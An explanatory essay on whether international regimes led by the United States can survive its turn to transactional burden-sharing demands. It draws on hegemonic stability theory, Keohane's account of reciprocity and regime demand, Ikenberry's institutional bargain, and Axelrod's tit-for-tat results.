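# Whether international regimes built by a dominant state survive when it turns to transactional bargaining

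## What is an international regime, and what changes when its leading state turns transactional?

An international regime is the set of rules, norms and procedures that a group of states follows in one area, such as trade, nuclear inspection or the treatment of diplomats. Some regimes rest on a treaty and have an organisation to run them, while others have neither. Since 1945 the United States has founded many regimes, and has often paid most of the cost or punished states that broke the rules. It still has the means to do so. But in 2017 it began to ask what other states would give in return for one commitment after another, and after a break it has done so much more widely since 2025. Such bargaining might strengthen a regime by getting free riders to pay. It might also erode members' reasons for complying.

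### What makes a set of rules a regime

The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave the usual definition of regimes in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982): "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge". Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are general rights and obligations, rules are specific instructions, and procedures are the ways members make decisions together.

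Export controls are rules that require government permission to sell listed goods or technology abroad. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated theirs through a committee in Paris, known as CoCom, to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The principle was the belief that Western machines and electronics would improve Soviet arms, and the norm was that no member should sell what the others had agreed to hold back. The rules were the lists of goods, and the procedure gave every member a veto over exceptions. CoCom had no treaty, so each government enforced the lists through its own law.

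Nuclear inspection is far more formal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors count nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the state's own records. This is an example of verification, which means the inspections, instruments and data that parties use to check that others keep an agreement.

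Krasner argued that an agreement may be a single exchange, whereas a regime is meant to make many agreements easier to reach. He cited Robert Jervis's example of the Korean War, in which both sides observed limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries. Jervis would not call this a regime, because each side was following its short-run interest and changed its conduct when that interest changed. In a regime, a government gives something up now because it expects others to do the same later, even though they have no specific obligation to.

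This definition seems too restrictive if read strictly. It requires some sense of general obligation, so a leading state that bargains over each obligation separately would already have destroyed the regime, even if its licensing officers and inspectors kept working. Krasner's account of how regimes change is more useful. When members alter rules or procedures but keep the principles and norms, the change is within the regime. When they abandon the norms, the regime itself has changed or gone. When practice drifts away from the rules, the regime has weakened. Spies who use diplomatic cover weaken the regime that protects envoys, but they don't challenge its norm because they hide what they do. Iran's government challenged the norm openly when it endorsed the groups that had seized American diplomats. By that reasoning, a leading state that openly declares its commitments negotiable may do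 more damage than one that cheats in secret.

Susan Strange, the sceptic in Krasner's volume, thought the word "regime" only hid the underlying interests and power. She argued that such arrangements are "only too easily upset" when bargaining power or a government's view of its interest shifts. If she was right, a regime should fail soon after its leading state changes its mind. Krasner (1982), in the project's closing article, *Regimes and the limits of realism*, allowed for a lag between a change in the underlying causes and a change in the regime. This possible lag makes recent evidence hard to interpret, because a regime that still works two years after Washington changed its terms may have survived or may still fail later.

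The leading state in such cases is a hegemon, a dominant state with enough of an advantage in resources to create a regime and pay for it or enforce it. *On American Hegemony, Part III*, a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on hegemonic stability theory, lists the hegemon's tools as threats, security guarantees, access to markets, aid, and the granting of status. The post also questions the strong claim that only a hegemon can produce a stable order, since a cartel of great powers or general consent might do it too.

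### One promise on two sets of terms

Robert Keohane's *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) provides the terms for describing the American turn to transactional bargaining. Under specific reciprocity, states exchange equal and identified favours, each conditional on the other. Under diffuse reciprocity, they keep their obligations because they expect benefits to roughly balance over time, and the partner may be a whole group. Keohane adapted the idea from the sociologist Peter Blau, who contrasted economic with social exchange. In economic exchange, the parties specify the benefits precisely and need no trust. In social exchange, they do each other somewhat indefinite favours within a general pattern of obligation.

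In the abstract of his 1986 article in *International Organization*, Keohane wrote that specific and diffuse reciprocity each have virtues and liabilities, and that neither is a perfect formula for cooperation. Under diffuse reciprocity, he observed in his notes, cooperation depends on the continued successful functioning of the group, not on how any particular member behaves. An ordinary member can therefore lapse without much harm, but a hegemon probably can't, because its money and enforcement are a large part of what keeps the group functioning. Reciprocity can also take forms between these two kinds. *Who owes whom, how much, and when*, a 2002 article, objects that scholars recognise only the two and so understand reciprocity less well than they could.

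NATO's central promise, in Article 5 of its treaty, is that members will treat an attack on one as an attack on all. On diffuse terms, the United States extends that promise to Belgium without asking what Belgium did for it this year. Over the decades, Belgium and the other allies supply bases, troops and diplomatic support, and nobody tallies the contributions. On specific terms, the United States makes the same promise but expects a defined contribution in return. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) cites the allies' pledge to spend 5 per cent of GDP on defence and adds that they "must now meet" it. De Hoop Scheffer, in *The Trump Administration's National Security Strategy*, reads the document as reaffirming American support for NATO but explicitly tying that support to Europe doing more.

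What the leading state demands in return for protection need not concern the defence of Europe. In May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio cast doubt on NATO's relevance after key allies had declined to back an American military operation, Epic Fury (Noury, 2026, *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit*), although the text of Article 5 had not changed.

Washington sometimes offers rewards for cooperation. The White House's strategy offers better commercial treatment, technology sharing and defence procurement to countries that take on more of their region's security and "align their export controls with ours". In CoCom, aligning export controls was part of being a member. When partners align in exchange for a reward, they may reasonably ask whether it is large enough, and they can raise the question again each year.

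### Four events that go by one name

Writers on the crisis of American leadership often treat four different events as one. A dominant state may lose its power, as Britain did before the First World War, when it conceded much of the western hemisphere to the United States because it could no longer meet all its commitments. It may keep its power and leave, as the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and the Paris climate accord. It may coerce other states, using threats or penalties to make them obey the rules or contribute. Or it may stay and demand new terms for keeping its promises.

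Coercion and repricing are the hardest to tell apart. When a hegemon threatens an ally for selling a forbidden machine, it is enforcing a rule, and it treats both the rule and its own commitment to it as settled. When it reprices, it makes that commitment negotiable. It might relax the control in exchange for a trade concession, or demand a payment for going on as before. The two overlap in practice, because an offer to keep a promise for a fee is also a threat to break it. The distinction still matters for prediction, because an ally under coercion knows which conduct will end the pressure, while an ally facing a repriced commitment has to guess the next demand.

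Stokes (2018), in *Trump, American hegemony and the future of the liberal international order*, sorted theories of hegemony into three kinds. A benign hegemon bears the cost of what it provides. A coercive hegemon makes others pay and loses legitimacy, because allied governments must answer to their own voters. A structurally advantaged hegemon gets back more than it spends through its position in the system, without coercion. Stokes placed the United States in the third group, citing among other evidence that the dollar was involved in 88 per cent of foreign-exchange trades in 2016, compared with 4 per cent for China's renminbi. If Stokes was right, the complaint that America gets a bad deal leaves out much of what it gains from its position.

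Most theory is about the loss of power. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, theorists link changes of order to the rise and decline of dominant states, which they usually attribute to uneven economic growth. Most of the data concern departures, which are easy to count because they have dates. Transactional bargaining is neither a loss of power nor a departure, and evidence about those applies to it only in part. When a state leaves, it stops paying but also stops blocking decisions, and the remaining members can reorganise without it. If it stays, it keeps its vote and its technology, and the others can't easily plan around a commitment it may still honour.

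Stokes, who described the policy early, called it "cost–benefit bilateralism", meaning that Washington would deal with other governments one at a time, judge each relationship by what it brought in, and distrust any regime that restricted its freedom of action. One-to-one deals nearly always favour the larger party, and they spare it the expense of underwriting a regime. In 2018 he found that the policy broke with the past mainly on trade and climate. He saw a good deal of continuity in security, where the administration had even added $1.4 billion to a fund for reassuring European allies. He expected American elites to "snap back" to the old approach after Trump's term because the country gained so much from it. That forecast has not held up well. The Biden administration rejoined the Paris accord but not the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and since 2025 the second Trump administration has extended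 cost–benefit bilateralism to the alliances that Stokes had found largely untouched.

### The administration's own reasons

The White House's clearest statement of the policy is an April 2025 speech by Stephen Miran, then chairman of its Council of Economic Advisers. In *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, Miran (2025) argued that the United States supplies the world with two public goods: a security umbrella, and the dollar and Treasury securities that other countries use as reserves. He said that Americans fund the security umbrella through taxes and bear the military risk, and that foreign demand for dollars keeps the currency too strong, which makes American goods uncompetitive and has helped to shrink the manufacturing workforce by more than a third from its peak.

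Miran's preferred outcome was for America to keep providing both goods and for the beneficiaries to share the cost. He suggested five ways for them to do it: accept American tariffs without retaliating, open their markets and buy more American goods, spend more on defence and on American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury". He also argued that a country without factories can't arm itself, so a hegemon that lets its industry run down will eventually be unable to protect others. On this view, getting the beneficiaries to share the cost is necessary to preserve the system.

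The claim about tariffs is the weak part of the speech. Miran argued that exporting countries bear most of the cost because they can't find another customer the size of America, though he acknowledged that most economists disagree. But the case for burden-sharing doesn't depend on this claim, because an ally that spends more on its own defence reduces the burden on the United States regardless of who pays the tariffs.

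President Trump's tariff order of the same month, printed in the Federal Register (2025), puts the complaint in historical terms. The postwar trading system, in his account, rested on incorrect assumptions, starting with the idea that if America led in lowering trade barriers, the rest of the world would follow. In Keohane's terms, Trump was saying that the United States had relied on diffuse reciprocity and other countries had not reciprocated. Under the replacement set out in a follow-up order in the Federal Register, Trump could cut the duties of partners that "align sufficiently with the United States on economic and national security matters", and he counted more than 75 that had already approached Washington. That is some evidence that pressure gets governments to negotiate, though it doesn't show that they made concessions. The orders are now of interest mainly for their reasoning,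 since Global Trade Alert's *United States of America* listing says the government revoked a later version of the tariffs on 24 February 2026.

The administration argues from sovereignty as well as fairness. In the strategy, the White House objects to international bodies that erode national independence and wants to reform them so that they "further American interests". In Athens in October 2026, Rubio defended an "unapologetic" pursuit of national power and urged NATO allies to become more self-reliant (Ruberry, 2026, *US 'unapologetic' in 'pursuit of national power,' Rubio says*). A month later, he condemned the "weaponization of international law" against American policy (Boston 25 News, *Rubio acknowledges 'people are struggling' economically in speech after GOP midterm wipeout*).

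Miran's and Rubio's arguments are in some tension. Miran wants other countries to pay for protection that will last for decades, and those countries will want some assurance that the United States will provide it. Accepting outside constraints is one way a government can give that assurance, but Rubio objects to such constraints on the United States.

Partners also have to guess how long the policy will last. A contributor to a collection by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, thought the strategy was as likely to be forgotten as to prove foundational, and that a crisis over Taiwan might put rivalry with China back at the centre of American policy. In November 2026 the Democrats won control of Congress.

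### What counts as survival

A regime survives if it keeps its members, their compliance and its function. It can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, every member of an export-control regime might stay and fully enforce its lists, but the regime would still lose its function if the target country bought the same machines from a state outside it. Members' motives don't matter for this test, so a regime that keeps a machine out of a rival's factory counts as working whether its members comply for a fee or out of obligation. Krasner might well say that a regime whose members comply for a fee has become a different regime. Those members may also be more easily swayed by a higher offer.

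The four possible outcomes differ partly in whether other states, called alternative leaders, take over the funding, enforcement or advocacy that the dominant state used to supply.

| Outcome | Members | Compliance | Function | Who pays and enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Stay | Holds | Continues | The dominant state, perhaps at a new price |
| Carried by others | Most stay | Mostly holds | Continues, perhaps in a narrower form | Alternative leaders |
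| Hollowed out | Stay | Falls away | Fails | Nobody reliably; the name and the meetings remain |
| Ended | Leave or dissolve it | Lapses | Stops, or passes to another regime | Nobody |

The Trans-Pacific Partnership is a regime carried by others, since the eleven remaining countries signed a revised version in 2018. CoCom's members closed it in 1994. Hollowing out is much harder to observe, because no government announces it. In late 2026 Deschide.md's *Rubio se îndreaptă spre NATO, pe fondul frustrării crescânde*, a report on a Moldovan news site, quoted diplomats who said that doubt about American support was deterring European countries from requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty. Any member may request these when it feels threatened, as Poland did in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. The diplomats are unnamed and their explanation is hard to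 check. If they are right, NATO has kept all its members and procedures, but some members have become afraid to use those procedures.

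## Does a regime need a dominant state to keep it going?

The best-known argument that a regime needs a dominant state to keep it going began as an explanation of the Great Depression. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger blamed the depth and length of the slump on the lack of any country that would stabilise the world economy. Britain had done so before the First World War and was still willing but no longer had the means, while the United States had the means but refused. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one country, and only one, to act as stabiliser.

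Political scientists generalized this into a claim about regimes called hegemonic stability theory. It holds that strong regimes, with precise rules that members obey, are most likely when a single state dominates, and that they weaken as that state declines. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008), a history of the debate, credits the name to Robert Keohane, who coined it in a 1980 paper without accepting the theory. Scholars who took up the theory paid little attention to the American half of Kindleberger's diagnosis, that the United States had the power to lead but was unwilling to, although this is closer to the present case than decline is.

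### Why one state would pay for everyone

Kindleberger treated stability as a public good, meaning that countries that don't pay for it can't be kept from enjoying it, and one country's use leaves as much for the rest. Each country therefore does best by free riding, or letting the others pay, but if they all do this, nobody pays. The economist Mancur Olson had worked out this logic in 1965. He had also identified the exception that Kindleberger needed, which is that a member of the group who gains more from the good than its full cost will provide it even if everyone else free rides.

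To provide the good in the world economy, the leading state had to keep its market open to imports, make long-term loans abroad when business was slack, and supply emergency money in a financial crisis. Kindleberger thought leadership required it to carry more than its share of the burden. Cohen describes the theory as "the Marshall Plan writ large". Kindleberger had helped to plan that American aid programme for rebuilding Europe while he was a State Department official in 1947.

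Stephen Krasner and Robert Gilpin developed the political side of the argument. In a 1976 article on trade, Krasner argued that a hegemon opens markets because openness serves its own interests, and that it has the means to get other states to follow. Gilpin, in books published in 1975 and 1981, argued that the most powerful states shape the rules of any system to suit themselves. In his account, rising states try to change those rules as power shifts, and keep trying as long as they expect to gain more than they lose.

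Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated a "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one, much as Stokes later distinguished benign from coercive hegemons. Miran's proposals for sharing the cost of American protection fit the coercive strand. The theory does not imply that a coercive regime is less stable than a benevolent one, as long as the hegemon keeps its power.

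The historical evidence for the theory is thin. It rests on two periods of dominance, Britain's in the nineteenth century and America's after 1945. Krasner's argument explained only three of the six periods he tested between 1820 and the 1970s. It failed to explain the interwar period, when the United States already had the world's largest economy but kept its tariffs high. Eichengreen (1987), in *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System*, examined the gold standard, the interwar years and the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates, which lasted until 1971. He looked separately at how each began, operated and broke down. According to Cohen, he found evidence for and against the theory, and hegemony seemed neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the outcomes.

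### Four states in place of one

The theory's logic also has a gap, which Keohane pointed out and Snidal explored further. Nothing in Olson's reasoning requires a single state to maintain the regime. A few states might do so together if each gains enough. Snidal therefore described hegemonic stability as a special case of the wider problem of how any group provides something that all its members want.

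Suppose a regime costs 100 a year to run. The dominant state gains 120 a year from it, so it can pay the whole cost and still be 20 better off. Four middle-sized states gain 30 each and pay nothing. If the dominant state stops paying, none of the four will replace it alone, because it would be spending 100 to gain 30. But together they gain 120, so they could cover the cost by paying 25 each, and each would be 5 better off than without the regime.

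Each of the four might still be tempted to free ride, but if one dropped out, the other three would have to pay 33 each for a gain of 30. They would stop as well, and the state that dropped out would lose its own net gain of 5. The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "k-group" for the smallest set of contributors that can profitably provide a good. When a group is exactly that size, every member can see that the regime depends on its payment. Adding a fifth state of the same kind would bring back the temptation to free ride, because any four could sustain the regime and each of the five would like to be the one that doesn't pay.

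Snidal went further and argued that a hegemon's decline could leave the group with a better outcome than it had at the hegemon's peak. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his defence of the idea ill-founded, but they built another model to support his conclusion that cooperation can outlast hegemony. Hausken and Plümper (1996) also used games in which nobody can enforce a promise to show that several leaders can provide a public good together. The case for small-group cooperation is therefore logically sound, but in practice the group also needs some organisation. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of cooperation among great powers, argues that shared resources are not enough without an institution that shapes the members' behaviour, since mistrust and poor information would otherwise undo their cooperation.

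The four states may not step in promptly. Each gains 30 while the dominant state pays but only 5 once they take over, so they have good reason to wait and see whether it is bluffing. The dominant state also has a reason to hold out, because if the four take over, it pays nothing and gains 120 a year instead of 20. The regime could lapse while each side waits for the other to pay.

On the same figures, hard bargaining can also save a regime. Suppose a new government in the dominant state believes that the country gains only 80 a year and wants to stop paying. If the four partners offer it 10 each, it again comes out 20 ahead by its own reckoning, and they keep 20 each instead of the 5 they would have on their own. This is the strongest case for burden-sharing, since all five do better than they would if the regime broke down. The most a partner will pay depends on its outside option, meaning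 what it can still obtain if it refuses the dominant state's terms and is cut off. Here that is worth 5, so no partner will pay more than 25.

Now suppose the regime depends on something only the dominant state supplies, such as satellite intelligence or a component in machines that other countries make. If a substitute costs the four another 60 a year, their bill rises to 160, or 40 each, and the group can't form. Their outside option is then worth nothing, and the dominant state can charge each of them up to 30. Any substitute that costs more than 20 a year has the same effect.

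The dominant state can also obstruct the group. If it imposes tariffs that cost each contributor 10 a year, a contributor that was gaining 5 a year now loses 5. If it remains a member, it may need only its vote to obstruct the others. The United States has blocked new appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals court since the Obama administration, eventually leaving the court with too few judges to hear a case (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas 2025, *Equilibrium Trade Regimes*). The other members could not have filled those seats by offering more money.

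Snidal's small group is therefore a better guide to what happens when a hegemon declines or leaves than when it stays and keeps its power. The example also fits export controls poorly. In the example, payments add up, so one state's money can replace another's, but with export controls no amount of spending on enforcement makes up for a capable supplier that keeps selling.

### Why members might keep a regime they would not have founded

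Hegemonic stability theory is about who will supply a regime. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) asked why governments would want one, and he developed his answer in *After Hegemony* (1984). He started from the economist Ronald Coase, who had shown that parties can reach any deal that benefits them all if their legal rights are clear, information is free and bargaining costs nothing. None of these conditions holds between governments. Keohane argued that governments value regimes because regimes partly make up for the lack of these conditions.

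A regime makes bargaining easier. Forty governments that dealt with one another in pairs would need 780 separate agreements. In a regime they share one text, one meeting place and one set of procedures, which makes each further agreement easier to reach. A regime also provides information. Reports and inspections show which members comply, officials who meet regularly learn whom they can trust, and a government that cheats on one rule risks losing trust on the others. Even selfish governments would give up something for these benefits.

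Keohane added that a regime is cheaper to keep than to create. Suppose that founding the regime in the example above costs 400 on top of the annual 100. The four middle-sized states would have a combined surplus of only 20 a year, so they would need twenty years to recover the 400, and most governments would not attempt it. But if a hegemon has already spent the 400, the four need only compare the annual cost with the annual gain, so they may maintain a regime they would never have founded. Carvalho and colleagues reach a similar result in a formal model of trade, where only a hegemon will found a rules-based regime but a weaker leader may preserve it.

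A dominant state that turns transactional and reopens its commitments one at a time brings back the bargaining costs that the regime had removed. The regime can still reduce those costs among the other members. Keohane's argument should therefore hold up best where members deal mostly with one another, and worst where nearly all their dealings are with the United States.

### The decline that did not happen

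Keohane assumed in the title of *After Hegemony* that American hegemony was over, which seemed obvious in the early 1980s. The United States had produced a third of the world's output in 1950 and less than a quarter by 1975, and in 1971 it had stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Susan Strange was one of the few who disagreed, pointing out that the country still led in technology, services and finance.

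Russett (1985), in *The mysterious case of vanishing hegemony; or, Is Mark Twain really dead?*, also disputed the decline. He distinguished a state's power base, meaning its resources, from its control over outcomes. America's share of the world's resources had shrunk, but events still largely went the way it wanted, particularly if one counted security as well as economics. He also questioned whether the goods it supplied were public, arguing that many of them particularly benefited the United States and that those benefits helped it keep control.

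Later events supported Russett on the first point. Krasner changed his mind, and in *Hegemonic stability theory* (1989) he and Michael Webb accepted that America's position had stabilised. In 2000 Keohane wrote that he should have listened to Strange. The United States still accounted for 26 per cent of world output in 2023, compared with China's 17 per cent, according to the figures Carvalho and colleagues use.

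This weakens Keohane's evidence considerably. In a passage of *After Hegemony* that Russett quotes, Keohane observed that the trade regime had eroded without leading to trade wars, and that governments were working hard to settle their disputes over steel, textiles and electronics. He took this as a sign that cooperation can outlast a hegemon. His theory may well be right, but if the hegemon was still there, the 1970s provide little evidence about what happens without one.

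Russett's second point is close to Stokes's argument that America gets back more than it spends. Some of these benefits never appear in a budget, which matters for a government that prices its commitments. Russett put particular weight on one such benefit, "cultural hegemony", which makes other countries more inclined to want what Americans want. A government that counts only payments and trade balances may conclude that it gains 80 when it gains 120, and give up a regime that was worth its cost.

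### What the leader gave up to win followers

The theories so far do little to explain why weaker states would agree to rules written by a much stronger one. John Ikenberry took up this question in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A country that has just won a great war is more powerful than it will be later. Weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The victor could impose its terms, but it would have to keep enforcing them, and they might not outlast its advantage.

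Ikenberry argued that the victor does better to limit its own power. It accepts rules that bind it too, gives weaker states a say in joint institutions and joins alliances it can't easily leave. In return, the weaker states join willingly and stop trying to resist. The victor gives up some of what it could take now and gets an order that still favours it when it is weaker. He thought a democracy could make this offer more credibly, because foreigners can watch its debates and lobby its officials. The 1945 settlement, with NATO and the postwar economic institutions, was his fullest example.

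DeLong, in *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, similarly describes a hegemon as the manager of an alliance, strong enough to lead and restrained enough that the others don't combine against it. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) attributes foreign support for American leadership to Washington's belief that making other countries secure and prosperous served its own interests. Ikenberry (2017), writing about President Trump's first months in office, picked out the complaints about "horrible deals" and allies that "aren't paying their bills". By the reasoning of *After Victory*, those allies had been consenting to American leadership in return for American restraint.

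An obvious weakness of Ikenberry's argument is that if the United States can easily drop its self-imposed limits, they were never much of a guarantee, and its allies may have had other reasons for going along. The most likely reason is fear of the Soviet Union, which was present for most of the period that best fits his argument. NATO's survival after 1991 supports him, although an alliance that is easy to maintain may continue for years without anyone relying on it heavily.

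Stein (1984), in *The hegemon's dilemma*, attributed the leader's generosity to its need for partners. Even a hegemon, he argued, can't create an open trading regime by itself, because trade opens through bargains over tariffs. Britain forced its way into the Turkish market in 1838 and opened China in 1842, but it could not impose free trade on its own colonies, some of which chose protective tariffs. It had to make concessions to bring in the other major powers. The regime that grew out of the Anglo-French treaty of 1860 was a network of agreements in which each state promised its partners the best terms it gave to anyone. In this period and again after 1945, the leading state accepted discrimination against its own exports to get agreement.

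Stein also thought such regimes were tougher than hegemonic stability theory implied. Britain's lead was shrinking by the 1880s, a decade historians usually call protectionist. But most of the new farm duties in Europe fell on American and Russian grain, and most European states had no trade agreement with the United States. France later adopted a two-tier tariff with a punitive upper rate. Only Portugal paid that rate throughout, while other countries paid it briefly as they negotiated better terms. Stein concluded that only a complete political rupture, of the kind war brings, can destroy a trade regime, and that a hegemon's decline can't do so alone.

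Stein's history supports the view that the alarm about transactional bargaining is overdone, because leading states have always bargained and their regimes have survived a good deal of it. But in his cases the leader made most of the concessions. Washington now wants its followers to make them, and his history contains much less evidence about that, apart from the agreements that Britain forced on weak countries.

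### Power without willingness

Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, calls current American policy "predatory hegemony", by which he means using a privileged position to extract concessions from allies and adversaries. The theories make different predictions about such a case, and some are easier to check than others.

| Argument | Prediction if the leader keeps its power but not its willingness | Evidence that would count against it |
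|---|---|---|
| Kindleberger | The regime fails unless another single state takes over | The regime works for years with nobody in the leader's place |
| Krasner and Gilpin | The regime lasts while power stays concentrated, on terms that favour the leader more | The regime fails although the distribution of power has not changed |
| Snidal | A small group carries the regime if it gains enough and the leader neither withholds a vital input nor obstructs | The group could afford to take over, faces no obstruction and still does not act |
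| Keohane | Members keep the regime because rebuilding it would cost more | Members soon abandon it for one-to-one deals |
| Ikenberry | Partners start to hedge even before the leader breaks a rule | Partners comply steadily on openly one-sided terms |
| Stein | Bargains get harder and narrower, but the regime survives short of war | The regime collapses in peacetime |

Kindleberger's case was the interwar United States, which had the power to lead the world economy but not the willingness, and it ended in disaster. However, the United States of 1929 had never led the economic order that collapsed around it, so other countries had not built their policies on American promises and had no American-made institutions to keep running. The interwar years therefore don't test Keohane's claim about inherited regimes.

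Krasner and Gilpin's arguments hold up better than one might expect if the test is whether members comply this year, since a strong hegemon can still punish and reward them. Ikenberry's argument is about how those members meanwhile make themselves less dependent on the hegemon. Both could be right about the same regime for quite a long time.

Shortly after Trump's second term began, Keohane returned to the subject with Joseph Nye in a Foreign Affairs article, *The End of the Long American Century* (Keohane and Nye 2025). They conceded several points to the administration. They had argued since 1977 that the less dependent side in an unequal trading relationship has more bargaining power. A country that buys more than it sells can threaten to close its market, and its partner has fewer imports to retaliate against. By their figures, China sells the United States about three times as much as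 it buys, the European Union 1.6 times and Canada 1.2 times. Tariff threats had already won concessions on immigration from Canada, Colombia and Mexico, and Keohane and Nye expected more. They also acknowledged that allies may take advantage of a leader that is too benign.

Keohane and Nye objected that this kind of leverage depends on other countries' need for America, and that using it roughly gives them a reason to need America less. Allies who regard Washington as an unreliable bully may do as it asks, but they will do so reluctantly and slowly, and will reduce their dependence where they can. They argued that the administration dwells on what free riders cost and forgets that the United States "gets to drive the bus", and so chooses the route. In 1984 Keohane had expected regimes to survive a loss of American power, whereas in 2025 he and Nye expected the American-led order to erode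 while the United States was still the most powerful country in the world. The two positions are compatible because Keohane assumed in *After Hegemony* that the hegemon would be weaker but still willing to cooperate.

Keohane and Nye have better evidence for the short-run half of their argument than for the long-run half. To show that attraction lasts longer than force, they contrast the Soviet Union, which sent troops into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968, with NATO, which held together without such measures. But NATO's members also had the Soviet army next door, and that would have kept many of them loyal to a much less attractive leader. Keohane and Nye also don't say how long it takes a country to reduce its dependence. A car exporter may find other customers within a few years, while a factory that relies on a machine with one supplier may wait a decade or more for an alternative.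 They do identify one limit that already applies to American leverage, which is that Washington needs Japan and South Korea as long as it competes with China, so it can't press its full advantage against them.

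## What does tit-for-tat bargaining do to cooperation?

Insisting on a favour for every favour can keep states cooperating even when they distrust one another and nobody can enforce their promises. Keohane started from this lack of enforcement in *Reciprocity in international relations*, arguing that cooperation between governments has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had already shown in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how such cooperation was possible. His result is the best theoretical support for transactional bargaining, but it holds only if the partners expect their relationship to last, and some kinds of transactional bargaining give them reason to doubt that.

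### How retaliation keeps two players honest

Axelrod used a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a player scores more by defecting, so two selfish players who meet once will both defect and get 1 point each instead of 3. In Axelrod's example from world politics, two industrial countries would both gain from free trade, but each does better by keeping its own barriers.

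Players who expect to meet again can punish each other. Around 1980, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game repeatedly against one another. The simplest of the fourteen entries, tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, whose designers had seen the results of the first. Tit for tat never outscored its opponent in any single game, but it won overall because it got so many opponents to cooperate.

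Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the surviving programs 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won 63 per cent of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant won 31 per cent. They also found that the original field was especially favourable to tit for tat. The tournaments are therefore good evidence that reciprocity can do well, but weaker evidence that it would do best among any set of partners.

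Axelrod's stability condition doesn't depend on who entered his tournaments. He wrote *w* for the weight of the next move relative to the present one, which is below 1 because players care less about later gains and because the relationship may end. Suppose a player facing tit for tat cheats once and then returns to cooperating. It gains 2 points now, by getting 5 instead of 3, and loses 3 on the next move, when its partner retaliates and it gets 0 instead of 3. The later loss counts as 3*w* now, so cheating once brings no net gain if *w* is at least two-thirds. Defecting on every move brings no net gain if *w* is at least one-half, so the two-thirds condition covers that too. When *w* is at least two-thirds, nobody facing tit for tat can do better than to cooperate.

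For other payoffs, let *T* be a player's payoff for defecting alone, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, and *S* for cooperating alone. Tit for tat is then stable if *w* is at least as large as both (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) and (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*).

Axelrod's findings give some support to governments that bargain hard. He concluded that players should answer a defection quickly, because a player that gets away with cheating learns that cheating works. He had expected to find that they should be slow to anger. He also argued that unconditional cooperation spoils the other player and leaves everyone else to deal with that player's behavior. If President Trump is right that other countries took advantage of American openness for decades, a prompt threat to withdraw it is roughly what Axelrod would have advised.

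A player using tit for tat never defects first and seeks no more cooperation than it gives. The strategy is also easy to understand, so the other player soon learns how to cooperate with it. A government that reopens its commitments to partners who have kept theirs is not playing tit for tat, even if it calls its policy reciprocity.

### Errors, groups and unequal partners

Even a government that does play tit for tat can start a cycle of retaliation by misreading its partner. Suppose both sides use the strategy and one wrongly concludes that the other has broken a rule. It retaliates, and the other side, seeing an unprovoked defection, retaliates in turn just as the first goes back to cooperating. They then alternate between 5 points and 0, averaging 2.5 a move instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Another error may restore cooperation or lock them into mutual defection at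 1 point each. If occasional errors continue indefinitely, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25, the same as if each chose its moves by tossing a coin.

Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misperceive any given move. Defection rose considerably, but tit for tat still won, because a second misperception often ended the cycle of retaliation that the first had started, and many of the other programs were less forgiving. He nevertheless suggested that players could do even better by retaliating with slightly less than they had received, or "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat". He cited a proposal that NATO should move one American division to Europe for every three that the Soviet Union mobilised, so that each round of responses would be smaller than the last.

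Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, list three ways of coping with errors. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without hitting back. A Pavlov player changes its move whenever its last one scored badly. But on Axelrod's payoffs, a generous player that forgives more than one defection in three makes cheating worthwhile even for a very patient partner. Generosity and contrition both require a government to accept a bad result for a while, which is difficult if it has promised voters never to accept a bad deal.

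Retaliation works less well in groups. Suppose a regime has ten members, that complying costs each of them 10 a year, and that each member's compliance is worth 2 to every member, including itself. When all ten comply, each comes out 10 ahead. If one cheats, the other nine are only 8 ahead. If one of those nine then retaliates by breaking the rule too, the cheat loses 2, but the eight members still complying also lose 2 each, or 16 in all. If those eight also play tit for tat, they will all defect the following year and the regime will collapse. Members can avoid this by punishing the cheat in another way, such as a tariff on its goods, but then somebody has to bear the cost, and a hegemon has often done so.

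The partners must also agree on what a fair exchange is, although security guarantees and the use of naval bases have no market price. Miran and Stokes disagree on whether the United States gains or loses from its position. A strong state can pressure a weaker one to accept its valuation. The article *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* describes the use of power as a kind of exchange, in which a state gives others the resources they need and they comply with its wishes.

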